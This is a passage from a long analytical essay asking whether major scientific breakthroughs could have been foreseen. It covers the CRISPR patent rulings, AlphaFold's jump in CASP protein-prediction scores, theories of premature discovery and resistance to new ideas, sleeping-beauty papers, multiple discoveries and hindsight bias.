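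Carroll raised a more specific doubt that was harder to dismiss, about whether Cas9 would work on chromatin, the tightly packaged form of DNA. Zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs find their targets with parts derived from proteins that naturally work on chromatin. Cas9 evolved in cells without chromatin, and it has to separate the two DNA strands and pair one with its guide. In the summer of 2012, nobody knew whether it could do that in chromatin.

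California's best evidence was that six research groups had used CRISPR in eukaryotic cells soon after the test-tube paper. The board took the number of groups as evidence of how much people wanted to try, which neither side disputed, but not as evidence that they expected it to work.

### How much work was left?

A second proceeding began in June 2019 over which side first invented the single-guide system for eukaryotic cells. In February 2022 the board again chose Broad, which had shown a working system by October 2012. To win, California had to prove an earlier "conception", a definite idea so complete that making it work took only ordinary skill.

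In May 2025 the appeals court set that ruling aside. White & Case's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Standard for Patent Conception in Ongoing CRISPR Dispute* explains that the board had wrongly required California's scientists to know that their invention would work. It should have asked whether their doubts had led them to change the idea, and whether routine methods would have been enough to put it into practice. Other laboratories' successes and failures were relevant to the second question.

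On 26 March 2026 the board reached the same result by the new route. It concluded that an ordinary specialist would have needed more instruction or "extensive research or experimentation" (Morrison Foerster, *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP*, 2026). Some laboratories had succeeded quickly after the June 2012 paper, but others had failed, including collaborators of California's own scientists (Knobbe Martens, *One Battle After Another*). The board thought the successful groups were more skilled than ordinary specialists. It defined an ordinary specialist as a practising research scientist with a doctorate who knows the routine methods, according to the law firm WSGR. The accompanying order, *Judgment* (Katz, 2026), refused California's disputed claims in all 14 of its applications. California filed a notice of appeal in May (Tesfaye, *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority in CRISPR-Cas9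 Interference*).

Noonan finds the board's reasoning hard to reconcile with the timing. He implies that if Zhang's group had exceptional skill, it should have been more than a few months faster than California's. He also complains that the board dwelt on the frustrations of California's scientists and ignored similar ones in Zhang's laboratory. He points out that every successful group used the single guide RNA, and that none of the others had thought of it before California disclosed it. That suggests the guide had been the main obstacle, though the failures after June 2012 suggest it was not the only one.

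The six successes are better evidence of how hard the work was than of how likely it had seemed to succeed. All six groups depended on the same fact, that Cas9 can work in a eukaryotic cell, so the board was right that their success shows little about how likely that fact had seemed in July 2012. But six groups would hardly have succeeded so quickly if, given that fact, the work had still required rare ingenuity.

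It hardly matters to a forecaster whether those groups had ordinary or exceptional skill, because the best laboratories in the field were known, had the necessary cells and methods, and had strong reason to set aside other work and try.

### The four questions

The answers differ for each surprise, so the table takes an insider's view shortly before each one.

| | Immune system (early 2007) | Programmable Cas9 (early 2012) | Editing in human cells (autumn 2012) |
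|---|---|---|---|
| Were the needed results and tools in print? | Yes | Nearly all, except that Cas9 needs tracrRNA to cut | Yes |
| Had anyone stated the possibility? | Yes, three groups in 2005 | Yes, in general terms, in 2008 and 2010 | Yes, in the June 2012 paper |
| Had anyone given good reason to expect success soon? | Yes | Not explicitly, though the papers of 2010 and 2011 supported it | Disputed |
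| How strong were the reasons for doubt? | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |

The US rulings so far imply that the answer for the disputed entry is "no" for an ordinary specialist, but "probably" seems a better answer for the field as a whole. Carroll's worry about chromatin was serious, but it was one identifiable risk, and several strong groups could test it within months. An insider might reasonably have thought it more likely than not that somebody would edit a human gene with Cas9 by the end of 2013. That forecast would have given a few months' notice.

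Only someone who followed two fields could have had longer notice. Most of the evidence about Cas9 before June 2012 was in papers on how bacteria resist viruses, while the people who most needed a programmable DNA cutter worked on animal and plant genes. After the Vilnius paper of 2011, a reader who knew both literatures could have made a sound case for testing Cas9 in human cells. Zhang's grant document suggests that he had started to make that case.

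## What had been published before AlphaFold?

Since 1994, researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. Fission, cloning, PCR and CRISPR had no regular public measurement like this. Anyone can extend the trend in earlier CASP scores and see how far AlphaFold's score departed from it.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, first entered CASP in 2018. Its system, now known as AlphaFold 1, won the hardest category by an unusually wide margin. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements on about two-thirds of the contest's targets.

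### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. In the cell the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of amino acids should fully determine the shape. If he was right, a computer could in principle work out the shape from the sequence.

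Biologists wanted to predict a protein's shape from its sequence because sequences are easier to determine. Measuring one structure in the laboratory can take years. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), public databases then held about 180 million protein sequences but only about 170,000 structures, roughly one for every thousand sequences. A computer can't check every possible shape, because a typical protein could have something like 10<sup>300</sup> of them.

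Software can predict a protein's structure by using the measured structure of a related protein as a template. Proteins with no recognisable relative of known structure are much harder, and they are the best test of whether a method can predict structure. CASP calls this category "free modelling". Below, "hard targets" means these proteins.

### How CASP keeps score

CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have recently solved but not released, or will soon solve. Entrants receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing who submitted each prediction. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that the targets are harder to predict, on average, than newly solved proteins in general.

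The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains the calculation. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one, find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.) For example, percentages of 40, 65, 85 and 98 would give a score of 72.

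A random prediction scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the overall fold is usually correct, and above about 75, many of the atomic details are too, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues' overview of the 2018 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2019). John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment.

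### Mutations as clues

The idea that led to AlphaFold came from evolution. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, and a mutation replaces one with a bulkier amino acid. The protein may work badly until another mutation replaces the other with a smaller one. Over millions of years, positions that touch therefore tend to change together. A researcher can line up the sequences of the same protein from many species, look for pairs of positions that vary together, and guess that those pairs touch. With enough correct guesses, software can reconstruct the protein's shape, as you could redraw a map from a list of which towns are next to each other.

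Researchers proposed predicting contacts between a protein's amino acids in the early 1990s, and CASP began scoring such predictions in 1996. From about 2000 to 2014, the precision of the best methods stayed at around 20%, meaning that about four in five of even their most confident long-range predictions were wrong.

One reason was indirect correlation. If position A touches B, and B touches C, then A and C will tend to vary together even if they are far apart. In a simple case where A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, A and C will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 without touching. A method that analyzes one pair at a time cannot distinguish this from a real contact.

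Direct coupling analysis deals with this by fitting one statistical model to all the positions at once. The model gives each possible sequence a probability:

P(sequence) ∝ exp[ Σ h<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) + Σ J<sub>ij</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) ]

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the amino acid at position i. The h terms describe which amino acids each position favours, and the J terms describe which combinations each pair of positions favours. If A's link to B and B's link to C fully explain the correlation between A and C, the J term for A and C is close to zero. Large J terms suggest real contacts.

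The mathematics was available well before anyone could use it on real proteins. AlQuraishi (2019), in *AlphaFold at CASP13*, traces the method to work from 1999, which its inventors could test only in simulation because databases did not yet contain large enough families of related proteins. The model needs large families because it has so many terms to estimate. A protein of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions with 400 possible amino acid combinations each, or nearly two million terms. Cheap DNA sequencing later supplied the data, and between 2009 and 2011 Martin Weigt, Faruck Morcos, Debora Marks and their colleagues applied such methods to real proteins.

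CASP's scores took a few years to improve. In 2014 the new methods produced accurate models of just two large hard targets. By 2016 most groups were using these methods, and the best precision had risen from 27% to 47%. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, called this the clearest case in CASP's history of a theoretical advance making models more accurate. Half of the 32 hard targets longer than 100 amino acids now had a model scoring above 50, a level that models of such proteins had almost never reached before. Moult and colleagues also expected the methods to become steadily more useful as sequencing projects added to the databases.

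### From contacts to AlphaFold 1

The next improvement came from deep neural networks, programs with many layers of numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. Researchers can draw a protein's contacts as a square grid, with a mark wherever two positions touch, and treat the grid as an image. Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago published the first major method of this kind in 2017. They trained a network on proteins of known structure to turn the noisy grid of correlations into a cleaner map of contacts.

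In November 2018, weeks before the results of that year's contest, Xu posted a paper on a network that predicted how far apart two positions in a protein were, instead of only whether they touched. It gave a probability for each range of distances, for instance a 10% chance that the positions were 4 to 4.5 ångströms apart. Some insiders expected this method to win.

AlphaFold 1 used the same idea, which DeepMind seems to have reached independently. Xu reduced each set of probabilities to an upper and lower limit on the distance. DeepMind kept all the probabilities and turned them into an energy that was lower for more likely distances. A standard procedure then adjusted the chain step by step until the total energy was as low as it could get. The team had started with more complicated ways of assembling the structure and found halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

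Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist then at Harvard, had also published a quite different approach, a network that went straight from sequence information to three-dimensional coordinates. Researchers call this "end-to-end" because they can compare the final shape with the real one and use the error to adjust every part of the network. It did badly in the 2018 CASP contest, so anyone judging by results would have ignored it. CASP's automatic checks rejected its raw predictions because some of the angles in the chain were physically impossible, and the network used much less evolutionary information than its rivals.

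### Extending the line

The table shows how the best results changed. The third column gives the results of the best single group, while the fourth, from CASP's summary, is based on the best model of each target from any group.

| Contest | Best contact precision | GDT on hard targets, best group | GDT on hard targets, best models from all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP11 (2014) | 27% | – | – |
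| CASP12 (2016) | 47% | about 40 | 52.9 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 70% | about 58 (AlphaFold 1) | 65.7 |
| CASP14 (2020) | about 70% | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) | about 85 |

The figures are not perfectly comparable. The blog post *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018) gives the 40 and 58, which are averages read off a chart by AlQuraishi. The 87.0 is a median from DeepMind. The 85 is where CASP's trend line for the most difficult targets ends. CASP's summary gives no average for 2014, but AlQuraishi describes that year's improvement as small.

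AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold 1's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. Its gain of 18 points therefore implies an earlier average of about 10 points per contest, which is enough for a simple extrapolation of the best group's score.

| Scores used | Points per contest | Forecast for 2018 | Forecast for 2020 | First contest at 87 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
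| Up to 2016 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 2026 |
| Up to 2018, average of last three gains | 12.7 | – | 71 | 2024 |
| Up to 2018, last gain only | 18 | – | 76 | 2022 |
| Actual result | – | 58 | 87 | 2020 |

AlphaFold 1 scored 8 points above the line. AlphaFold 2 scored 27 points above the old line and 11 above the steepest of the three lines. The surprise is smaller when using the best models from all groups. Repeating the gain of 12.8 points would have led to a score of 78.5 in 2020, about 6 or 7 points below the actual score.

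A reader in 2018 who assumed that the latest gain would repeat itself would have made a forecast that was about two years late. But that reader would have needed a reason to trust one data point, because the best scores had been almost flat for the decade before 2012. Someone who fitted a line to the whole history would have expected far less. Points near the top of the scale are also harder to gain. A model can score 58 with the right fold and inaccurate details, while a score of 87 requires most of the chain to lie within an ångström or two of its true position.

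### What insiders expected

AlQuraishi wrote *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) within days of that year's contest. He reported that at least one researcher there had asked him, "What just happened?" He called AlphaFold 1 "an anomalous leap", with roughly two contests' worth of progress in one. If the new trend continued, he wrote, the best average score might reach about 85 in two more contests, or four years, and the problem of overall shape could then be called solved. But he saw "no real reason" to expect this without new conceptual breakthroughs, and thought that people might have left the meeting too optimistic.

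His published letter of May 2019 put the same forecast at about five years. A July 2019 article on the data-science site KDnuggets, *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13*, put it at about four, though it may have repeated his estimate. The contest's assessors were enthusiastic too. In *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, Abriata and Dal Peraro wrote of "2 consecutive huge transformations" and listed protein size and the supply of related sequences as the remaining limits. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought the new methods had essentially solved the prediction of a single protein's overall fold, provided enough related sequences were available.

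After the 2020 contest, some people quoted AlQuraishi's essay as a correct prediction, but he did not accept the credit. He wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had expected a median score between 70 and 90 in 2022, and scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that it had reached about 80. Its median over all targets, including easy ones, was 92.4. He wrote that he had never expected to see science move so fast.

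AlQuraishi had never written down his late-2020s forecast, so it rests on his memory. But hindsight bias would have led him to remember expecting the result sooner, and he remembered expecting it later than it came. In DeepMind's announcement, the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted", which suggests that AlQuraishi was one of the more optimistic insiders.

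Forecasters later expected too much of DeepMind. In December 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), which asked whether a company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, would win the main category in 2022. Forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but it did not happen. They were right about the technology, since the most successful entries incorporated AlphaFold, but other groups won with it.

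### What AlphaFold 2 added

Most methods before AlphaFold 2, including AlphaFold 1, worked in separate stages. One program summarised the related sequences as a table of pairwise correlations, a network turned the table into distances, and a third procedure built a shape to fit those distances. Each stage discarded information, and the predicted distances could be inconsistent with any real shape.

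AlphaFold 2 is a single network trained end to end. It works on the related sequences themselves and on a table of pairs of positions, repeatedly passing information back and forth between the two. A final stage produces three-dimensional coordinates. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues list the other main changes in their overview of the 2020 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021). The designers built some facts about protein chemistry into the network, had it estimate its own error at every position, and replaced the image-processing layers of AlphaFold 1 with attention, which lets a network learn which parts of its input to take into account at each step.

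Many of the ideas in AlphaFold had already been published. AlQuraishi's model and one by John Ingraham and colleagues were end-to-end. Attention was common in language software, and researchers had recently described networks that handle three-dimensional objects correctly regardless of rotation. AlQuraishi's group had been working on such networks for two years, and he found it "a bit painful to get scooped". But nobody had published a design that combined these ideas with the full evolutionary record, or any evidence that such a design would reach atomic accuracy.

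Specialists had a particular reason to expect slow progress on the last stretch of structure prediction. CASP added a category for refining rough models in 2008 on the assumption that statistical methods could get only so far, and that the final details would require simulating the forces between atoms. AlQuraishi says he might have agreed. Refinement by simulation had made little headway in the two contests before AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 predicted the details without it, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the assumption had apparently been wrong.

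The contact scores would not have helped a forecaster either, because they hardly changed between 2018 and 2020 while the accuracy of the final structures rose sharply. Contact precision had tracked progress very well while everyone built structures from contacts, but it stopped doing so when the method changed.

### How quickly others followed

In the 2020 contest, another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares average results on the hard targets using the TM-score, a measure of similarity with a maximum of 1. AlphaFold 2 scored 0.84, and David Baker's group at the University of Washington, one of the strongest in the field, scored 0.61.

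DeepMind only outlined its method in its conference talk, which annoyed AlQuraishi and others, and did not publish the full description until July 2021. By then Baker's group had built its own network, RoseTTAFold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe its reported accuracy as similar to AlphaFold 2's. That seems generous given a later comparison on the targets of the 2022 contest, which Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* summarises. AlphaFold 2, run with its standard settings, scored 73 on average. ESMFold, which does not need a set of aligned sequences, averaged 61.6 and still outperformed RoseTTAFold on more than 80% of the targets.

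Even so, Baker's group made a large advance in well under a year, using public data and an outline of DeepMind's method. This suggests that the necessary skills and tools already existed outside DeepMind. But the group might have taken longer without DeepMind's result, because it already knew that the goal was achievable and roughly how to reach it. Something similar had happened after 2018, when details of AlphaFold 1 were easier to find. By 2020, free automatic services performed about as well as the best entries of 2018.

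Academic groups might have caught up faster if they had shared more. AlQuraishi thought that Xu's group and Yang Zhang's group in Michigan, which came second in 2018, together knew enough to rival AlphaFold 1. But the groups tended to keep new methods secret until each contest was over, so journal readers could be up to two years behind the field.

### Was the problem solved?

In November 2020 CASP announced that DeepMind had solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge. Kryshtafovych and colleagues later limited the claim to single proteins with a well-defined shape.

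One objection is that AlphaFold 2 relies on related sequences, while a real protein folds without them. This objection is weaker than it was for earlier methods, because accuracy on hard targets in the 2020 contest no longer fell as the number of related sequences shrank. In larger tests, however, DeepMind found some decline below about 30 sequences.

Others object that predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how the chain gets there. AlQuraishi agrees that the folding process remains an open scientific problem, and says it might take 5 years or 100 to solve. He still considers the problem of predicting a single protein's shape solved, because specialists now know what they would have to do to handle the exceptions, even if the work is long. This seems the most sensible reading, since "protein folding" had come to mean several problems and AlphaFold 2 solved the one that CASP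 had been measuring.

Later contests support a claim of that size. In 2022 the accuracy of predicted contact surfaces between proteins in a complex almost doubled. Predictions of single proteins have improved less. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* (2025) reports results for 12 single-chain targets from the 2024 contest, CASP16. The research team's own installation of AlphaFold 2 averaged 82.5, and the newer AlphaFold 3 averaged 83.8. Taking the best of each system's five top-ranked predictions, rather than the first, raises the averages to 83.0 and 87.0, so part of the remaining difficulty is recognising the best prediction. Twelve proteins are too few for firm conclusions, but they show that difficult cases remained.

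### The four questions

By late 2018 the literature contained nearly everything that AlphaFold 1 used, although the key paper on predicting distances came out only weeks before the results. The sequences, the known structures and most of the separate ideas that AlphaFold 2 used were public by 2020, but the literature did not contain the design that combined them or any sign of how well it would work.

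Hundreds of researchers had been working openly for decades on predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and Anfinsen had given a good reason to think that the sequence determines the structure.

Insiders had better grounds to expect success soon than in any of the earlier cases except CRISPR. After the 2018 contest, a reader could reasonably have expected computers to predict the overall shape of most proteins by about 2022 or 2023, and AlQuraishi had publicly predicted this, with conditions. Few had good reason to expect near-experimental accuracy by 2020, though a forecaster who took the latest trend seriously should have given it perhaps a one-in-ten chance.

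The reasons for doubt were moderate. Scores had previously stagnated for a decade, the methods needed many related sequences, and work on the fine details had stalled. These observations were about existing methods and did not imply that a different method would fail.

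## Which signs recur across the cases, and why did insiders discount them?

AlphaFold is the only one of the five cases in which an insider could have roughly predicted the date of the breakthrough by extending a trend line. The other four also had signs, but of different kinds.

| Case | Earliest strong precursor | Years to breakthrough | Kind of sign | Main reason for doubt | Who was surprised |
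|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (1938) | Too many half-lives in Fermi's uranium, 1934 | 4 | Unexplained anomaly | Accepted theory ruled out large fragments | Nearly all nuclear physicists |
| Dolly (1996) | Lambs cloned from embryo cells, 1986 | 10 | Success in an easier version | Every attempt with adult mammals had failed | The public and many biologists, livestock researchers less so |
| PCR (1983) | Kleppe's copying experiment and proposal, 1971 | 12 | Untested suggestion, later with all components available | The group that proposed it had given it up | Molecular biologists who had never heard of the proposal |
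| CRISPR editing in human cells (2013) | Proof that CRISPR attacks DNA, 2008 | About 4 | Untested suggestion, then success in an easier version | Cas9 might not work on chromatin | Mostly people outside gene editing |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Jump in contact precision, 2016 | 4 | Steep measured trend | A decade of flat scores, and stalled work on fine details | Most of the field, by the accuracy |

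The length of the warning depends heavily on which earlier work one counts from. For Dolly, it was 34 years counting from Gurdon's frogs of 1962, but four months counting from the cultured-cell paper of March 1996. For AlphaFold 2, it was 21 years counting from the mathematics of 1999, but two years counting from AlphaFold 1.

### Which signs gave a date?

Fermi's extra half-lives suggested that something was wrong with the accepted account of uranium, but nobody could tell from them how long an explanation would take.

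Untested suggestions were no better as a guide to timing. Noddack's came true after 4 years, Kleppe's after 12 and Spemann's after 58, so an insider who knew only that a suggestion was sound could not have predicted how long it would take.

When all the components of an advance are available, an insider can work out the earliest possible date for it, which is useful but easily mistaken for the likely date. Hamilton Smith thought people could have used PCR from about 1976, but it took another seven years.

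Success on an easier version of a problem helped predict when the full result would come if only one step remained and laboratories could try it with what they already had. Cas9 cut chosen DNA in a test tube about seven months before the first papers on its use in human cells. The warning was short partly because researchers move on to the next step before their own papers come out. When Roslin's paper on cultured embryo cells appeared, the embryo that became Dolly was already growing. When the remaining step was large, as it was from cloning frogs to cloning sheep, the wait lasted decades.

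A steep measured trend was the only sign that an insider could have used to predict the year of a breakthrough without judging the science. Extrapolating from the latest gain would have predicted AlphaFold 2 about two years later than it arrived, which is still much better than any forecast available for PCR.

### Claims that did not connect

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if nobody could connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps.

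His main example was Oswald Avery's finding in 1944 that DNA could pass a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Most geneticists believed that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, so they could not see how it would carry information. Only one of 20 essayists at a 1950 symposium on the first half-century of genetics gave Avery's work more than a passing mention. Chemists then showed that the proportions of the four units varied between species. When a 1952 experiment with viruses also indicated that DNA carried hereditary information, biologists accepted the conclusion almost at once.

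Pirie (1972) disputed that Avery's result had been slow to register. In *Avery in Retrospect*, he argued that references cited by Joshua Lederberg and Robert Olby were enough to show that many biologists soon saw its importance. Stent accepted that people had noticed the work and even thought it important, and said only that geneticists could not do much with it.

Fission fits Stent's account best of the five cases, because physicists knew of no way to get from accepted theory to a uranium nucleus breaking in two. But Meitner and Frisch found one within days of hearing about the barium, using hardly any new physics, so the simple logical steps existed by 1938 and nobody had taken them. An insider can't use Stent's test to tell whether a connection is impossible or just undiscovered, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

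PCR fits Stent's account very badly, since every step of it was textbook chemistry by 1982. It is closer to what Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, called a "postmature" discovery, one that people judge in retrospect to have come late. Cloning and AlphaFold do not fit Stent's account either. Specialists could easily connect both to what they already knew, and doubted only whether either was feasible.

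Stent thought that scientists could apply his test for prematurity to current claims as well as old ones. His example was 1960s reports that an untrained animal could acquire a memory from an extract of a trained animal's tissues. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check the claim, which Stent considered reasonable because it was premature "whether true or false". If true and false claims can both be premature, the label doesn't help scientists decide whether to ignore a claim, though it explains why they do.

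### Resistance

In a 1961 paper, the sociologist Bernard Barber argued that scientists themselves resist discoveries because they are attached to existing theories and methods, defer to people of high standing, and distrust outsiders to their specialty. He added that older scientists often resist younger ones. In the paper's subtitle, quoted by Lederberg (2004) in *resistance to scientific discovery*, Barber complained that scholars had examined this resistance less than religious and ideological resistance.

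Insiders discounted some of the signs in every case except perhaps AlphaFold. Noddack's earlier claim to have discovered an element was in doubt, and she published in a journal that few physicists read. Meitner told Strassmann, a chemist, to leave the barium to the physicists. Journals turned down Mojica's paper on CRISPR, and Mullis's colleagues showed little interest in PCR.

But resistance usually faded fast once the evidence was good. Two other groups published the same idea as Mojica within six months of his paper, and Cetus accepted PCR when it improved the sickle-cell test. Davor Solter fits Barber's argument awkwardly, because he co-wrote the sentence calling mammal cloning "impossible" and twelve years later welcomed the result that made cloning from adults look likely. Resistance probably did the most damage in Berlin, where it seems to have kept Strassmann's barium finding unpublished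 for more than two years.

Resistance can also be sensible. In 1914–16 the chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Leading authorities thought it ridiculous, and others rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Yet Polanyi defended his colleagues' behaviour. Stent quotes him as saying that evidence against the accepted view "has to be disregarded, even if it cannot be accounted for", in the hope that it will turn out to be false or irrelevant. Most odd readings in a laboratory come from dirt, bad wiring or a mislabelled bottle, and a group that investigated every one would get little else done.

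Insiders repeatedly took the failure of one method as evidence against the goal, a specific mistake that neither Stent nor Barber quite describes. The calculation that ruled out fission assumed that a neutron knocks out a ready-made fragment. The conclusion that cloning was "impossible" came from experiments with fertilised mouse eggs. Khorana's group had tried repeated copying on a gene that folds up on itself. Protein researchers concluded from their own stalled methods that the last details would require simulating the forces between atoms. In each case the evidence was sound, but the conclusion also covered methods that nobody had tried.

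An insider could have checked for this mistake at the time by asking exactly what had failed. The answer would have removed a reason to be confident that no other method could work, though it would not have shown that one would.

### Knowledge that nobody had put together

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, had a different explanation, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". One group of papers may show that A affects B, and another that B affects C. If nobody reads both, nobody notices that A may affect C, even though the evidence has been published.

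His example in 1986 was fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold or stress makes the blood vessels in the fingers clamp shut. He worked it out from published papers alone:

1. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have thicker blood, platelets that clumped too easily, and vessels that constricted too readily.
2. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood thinner, made platelets less likely to clump, and made vessels less reactive.
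3. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other.
4. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed Raynaud's attacks in the cold, but only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

Swanson's reasoning produces a hypothesis, not a forecast. Fish oil might have changed the blood too little to matter, and a thousand topics can be paired in almost half a million ways, most of them worthless. Still, his account fits more of the five cases than Stent's or Barber's. It covers the two traditions that Meitner and Frisch combined, the heat-resistant enzyme that nobody seems to have connected with Kleppe's plan, and the gap between the literatures on Cas9 and gene editing.

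In *Towards an Explanatory and Computational Theory of Scientific Discovery*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2009) build a general theory on the same idea, that major discoveries often connect separate patches of knowledge. They also describe an older model by William Goffman and Glynn Harmon, in which a field either has too little information for a discovery or has enough but hasn't yet put it in the right order. There was enough information for PCR in 1982, but not for fission until December 1938, because the chemical proof was missing even though the energy calculation was available. The model is hard to use in advance because nobody knows how much information is enough until the discovery has been made.

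### How often do neglected papers turn out to matter?

Citations are a rough measure of neglect. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) uses "sleeping beauties" to mean papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention. Of about a million papers published in 1988, van Raan found 48, or about one in 20,000, that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four. In his fitted equation, doubling the number of later citations makes such papers about 100 times rarer.

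The rate depends on the definition. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) and *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) used the same search method with different settings. The 2015 study found that, of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, 52 then averaged at least five citations a year for two years. The 2019 study put the chance at about one in a thousand for medical papers with few or no early citations.

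Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted a measure without arbitrary cut-offs. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and add up how far the paper falls short of the line in between:

B = Σ [ c<sub>0</sub> + (c<sub>m</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>) × t/t<sub>m</sub> − c<sub>t</sub> ] / max(1, c<sub>t</sub>), summed from t = 0 to t = t<sub>m</sub>

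Here c<sub>t</sub> is the number of citations in year t, and c<sub>m</sub> is the number in the best year, t<sub>m</sub>. Suppose a paper has no citations until year 10, when it gets 20. The line rises by 2 a year, so the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and B is 90. If it had instead received 2 citations a year from year 1 to year 9, B would be only 36, because dividing by c<sub>t</sub> lowers the score for early citations. A paper whose citations rise along the line scores 0.

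Ke and colleagues applied this to 22,379,244 papers, found no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is "not exceptional". This is compatible with van Raan's account, since his equation also describes a continuous range and he thought there might be 100 to 1,000 milder cases a year. Extreme cases are rare in both accounts.

Chance alone does not explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, while a real paper from 1951 scored 1,722. Their results also support Swanson, since about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. The results fit Barber's emphasis on standing less well, since one of the top 15 is a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics co-written by Einstein.

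These papers did not prompt the later discoveries. Van Raan's most extreme example is a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, which went uncited for ten years. Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon in 1995, and a colleague remembered only then that Romans had described it. Kleppe's 1971 paper, the nearest thing to a sleeping beauty among the five cases, seems to have played no part in Mullis's invention. Nobody can calculate B for a paper until its citations have peaked, and by then the surprise is over.

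### When several groups arrive together

Simultaneous work looks like a more promising sign that a discovery is near than neglected papers do. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) discussed thousands of cases in which scientists independently made similar discoveries. He wrote that these cases suggest a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 examples in 1922.

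Merton counted 264 such discoveries, of which 179 were made by two people or groups, 51 by three and 17 by four. The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that luck would produce much the same pattern. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, then on average nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15.

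If Price's account is even roughly right, many discoveries can be within reach for years before anyone makes them, and PCR looks like one of these. It also counts as a multiple by Merton's definition, which includes rediscoveries made years apart, so a multiple does not always mean that a field was about to succeed.

Stent also objected that historians who look closely at multiple discoveries rarely find them identical. He thought that without Watson and Crick the structure of DNA would have emerged in pieces over months or years, with several wrong versions in between. This matters less to a forecaster than it did to Stent, because even on his account the structure would still have been found.

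Research groups can also agree on a mistake. From 1934 to 1938, researchers in Rome, Berlin and Paris all believed they had made elements beyond uranium, but they were mostly studying fission products.

Rivals may also pursue a problem because the reward is large rather than because success is near, as the US patent judges pointed out about the six groups that used Cas9 in complex cells. The number of rivals is therefore weak evidence that a discovery is close unless one also knows why they joined.

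The three groups that linked CRISPR to immunity in 2005 are better evidence that a result was close, because no great prize had drawn them and each already had results. Similarly, DeepMind and Jinbo Xu both had working methods for predicting distances in proteins in 2018, two years before AlphaFold 2. Insiders judging whether a result is close should give much more weight to rivals who have independently solved part of the problem than to rivals who have only started working on it.

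## How much of the apparent warning comes from hindsight?

The people who picked out Noddack's sentence, Kleppe's paragraph and Fermi's surplus half-lives already knew what to look for, so hindsight bias can affect how they read the earlier evidence. Histories of discovery also leave out most of the signs that led nowhere, which would mislead even an unbiased reader. Psychologists have measured hindsight bias many times and usually found it moderate, so this omission is probably the bigger problem.

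### Experiments on hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments that many later studies copied (reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only this description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which of four possible outcomes had happened. Each group read a different outcome, so only one group read the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

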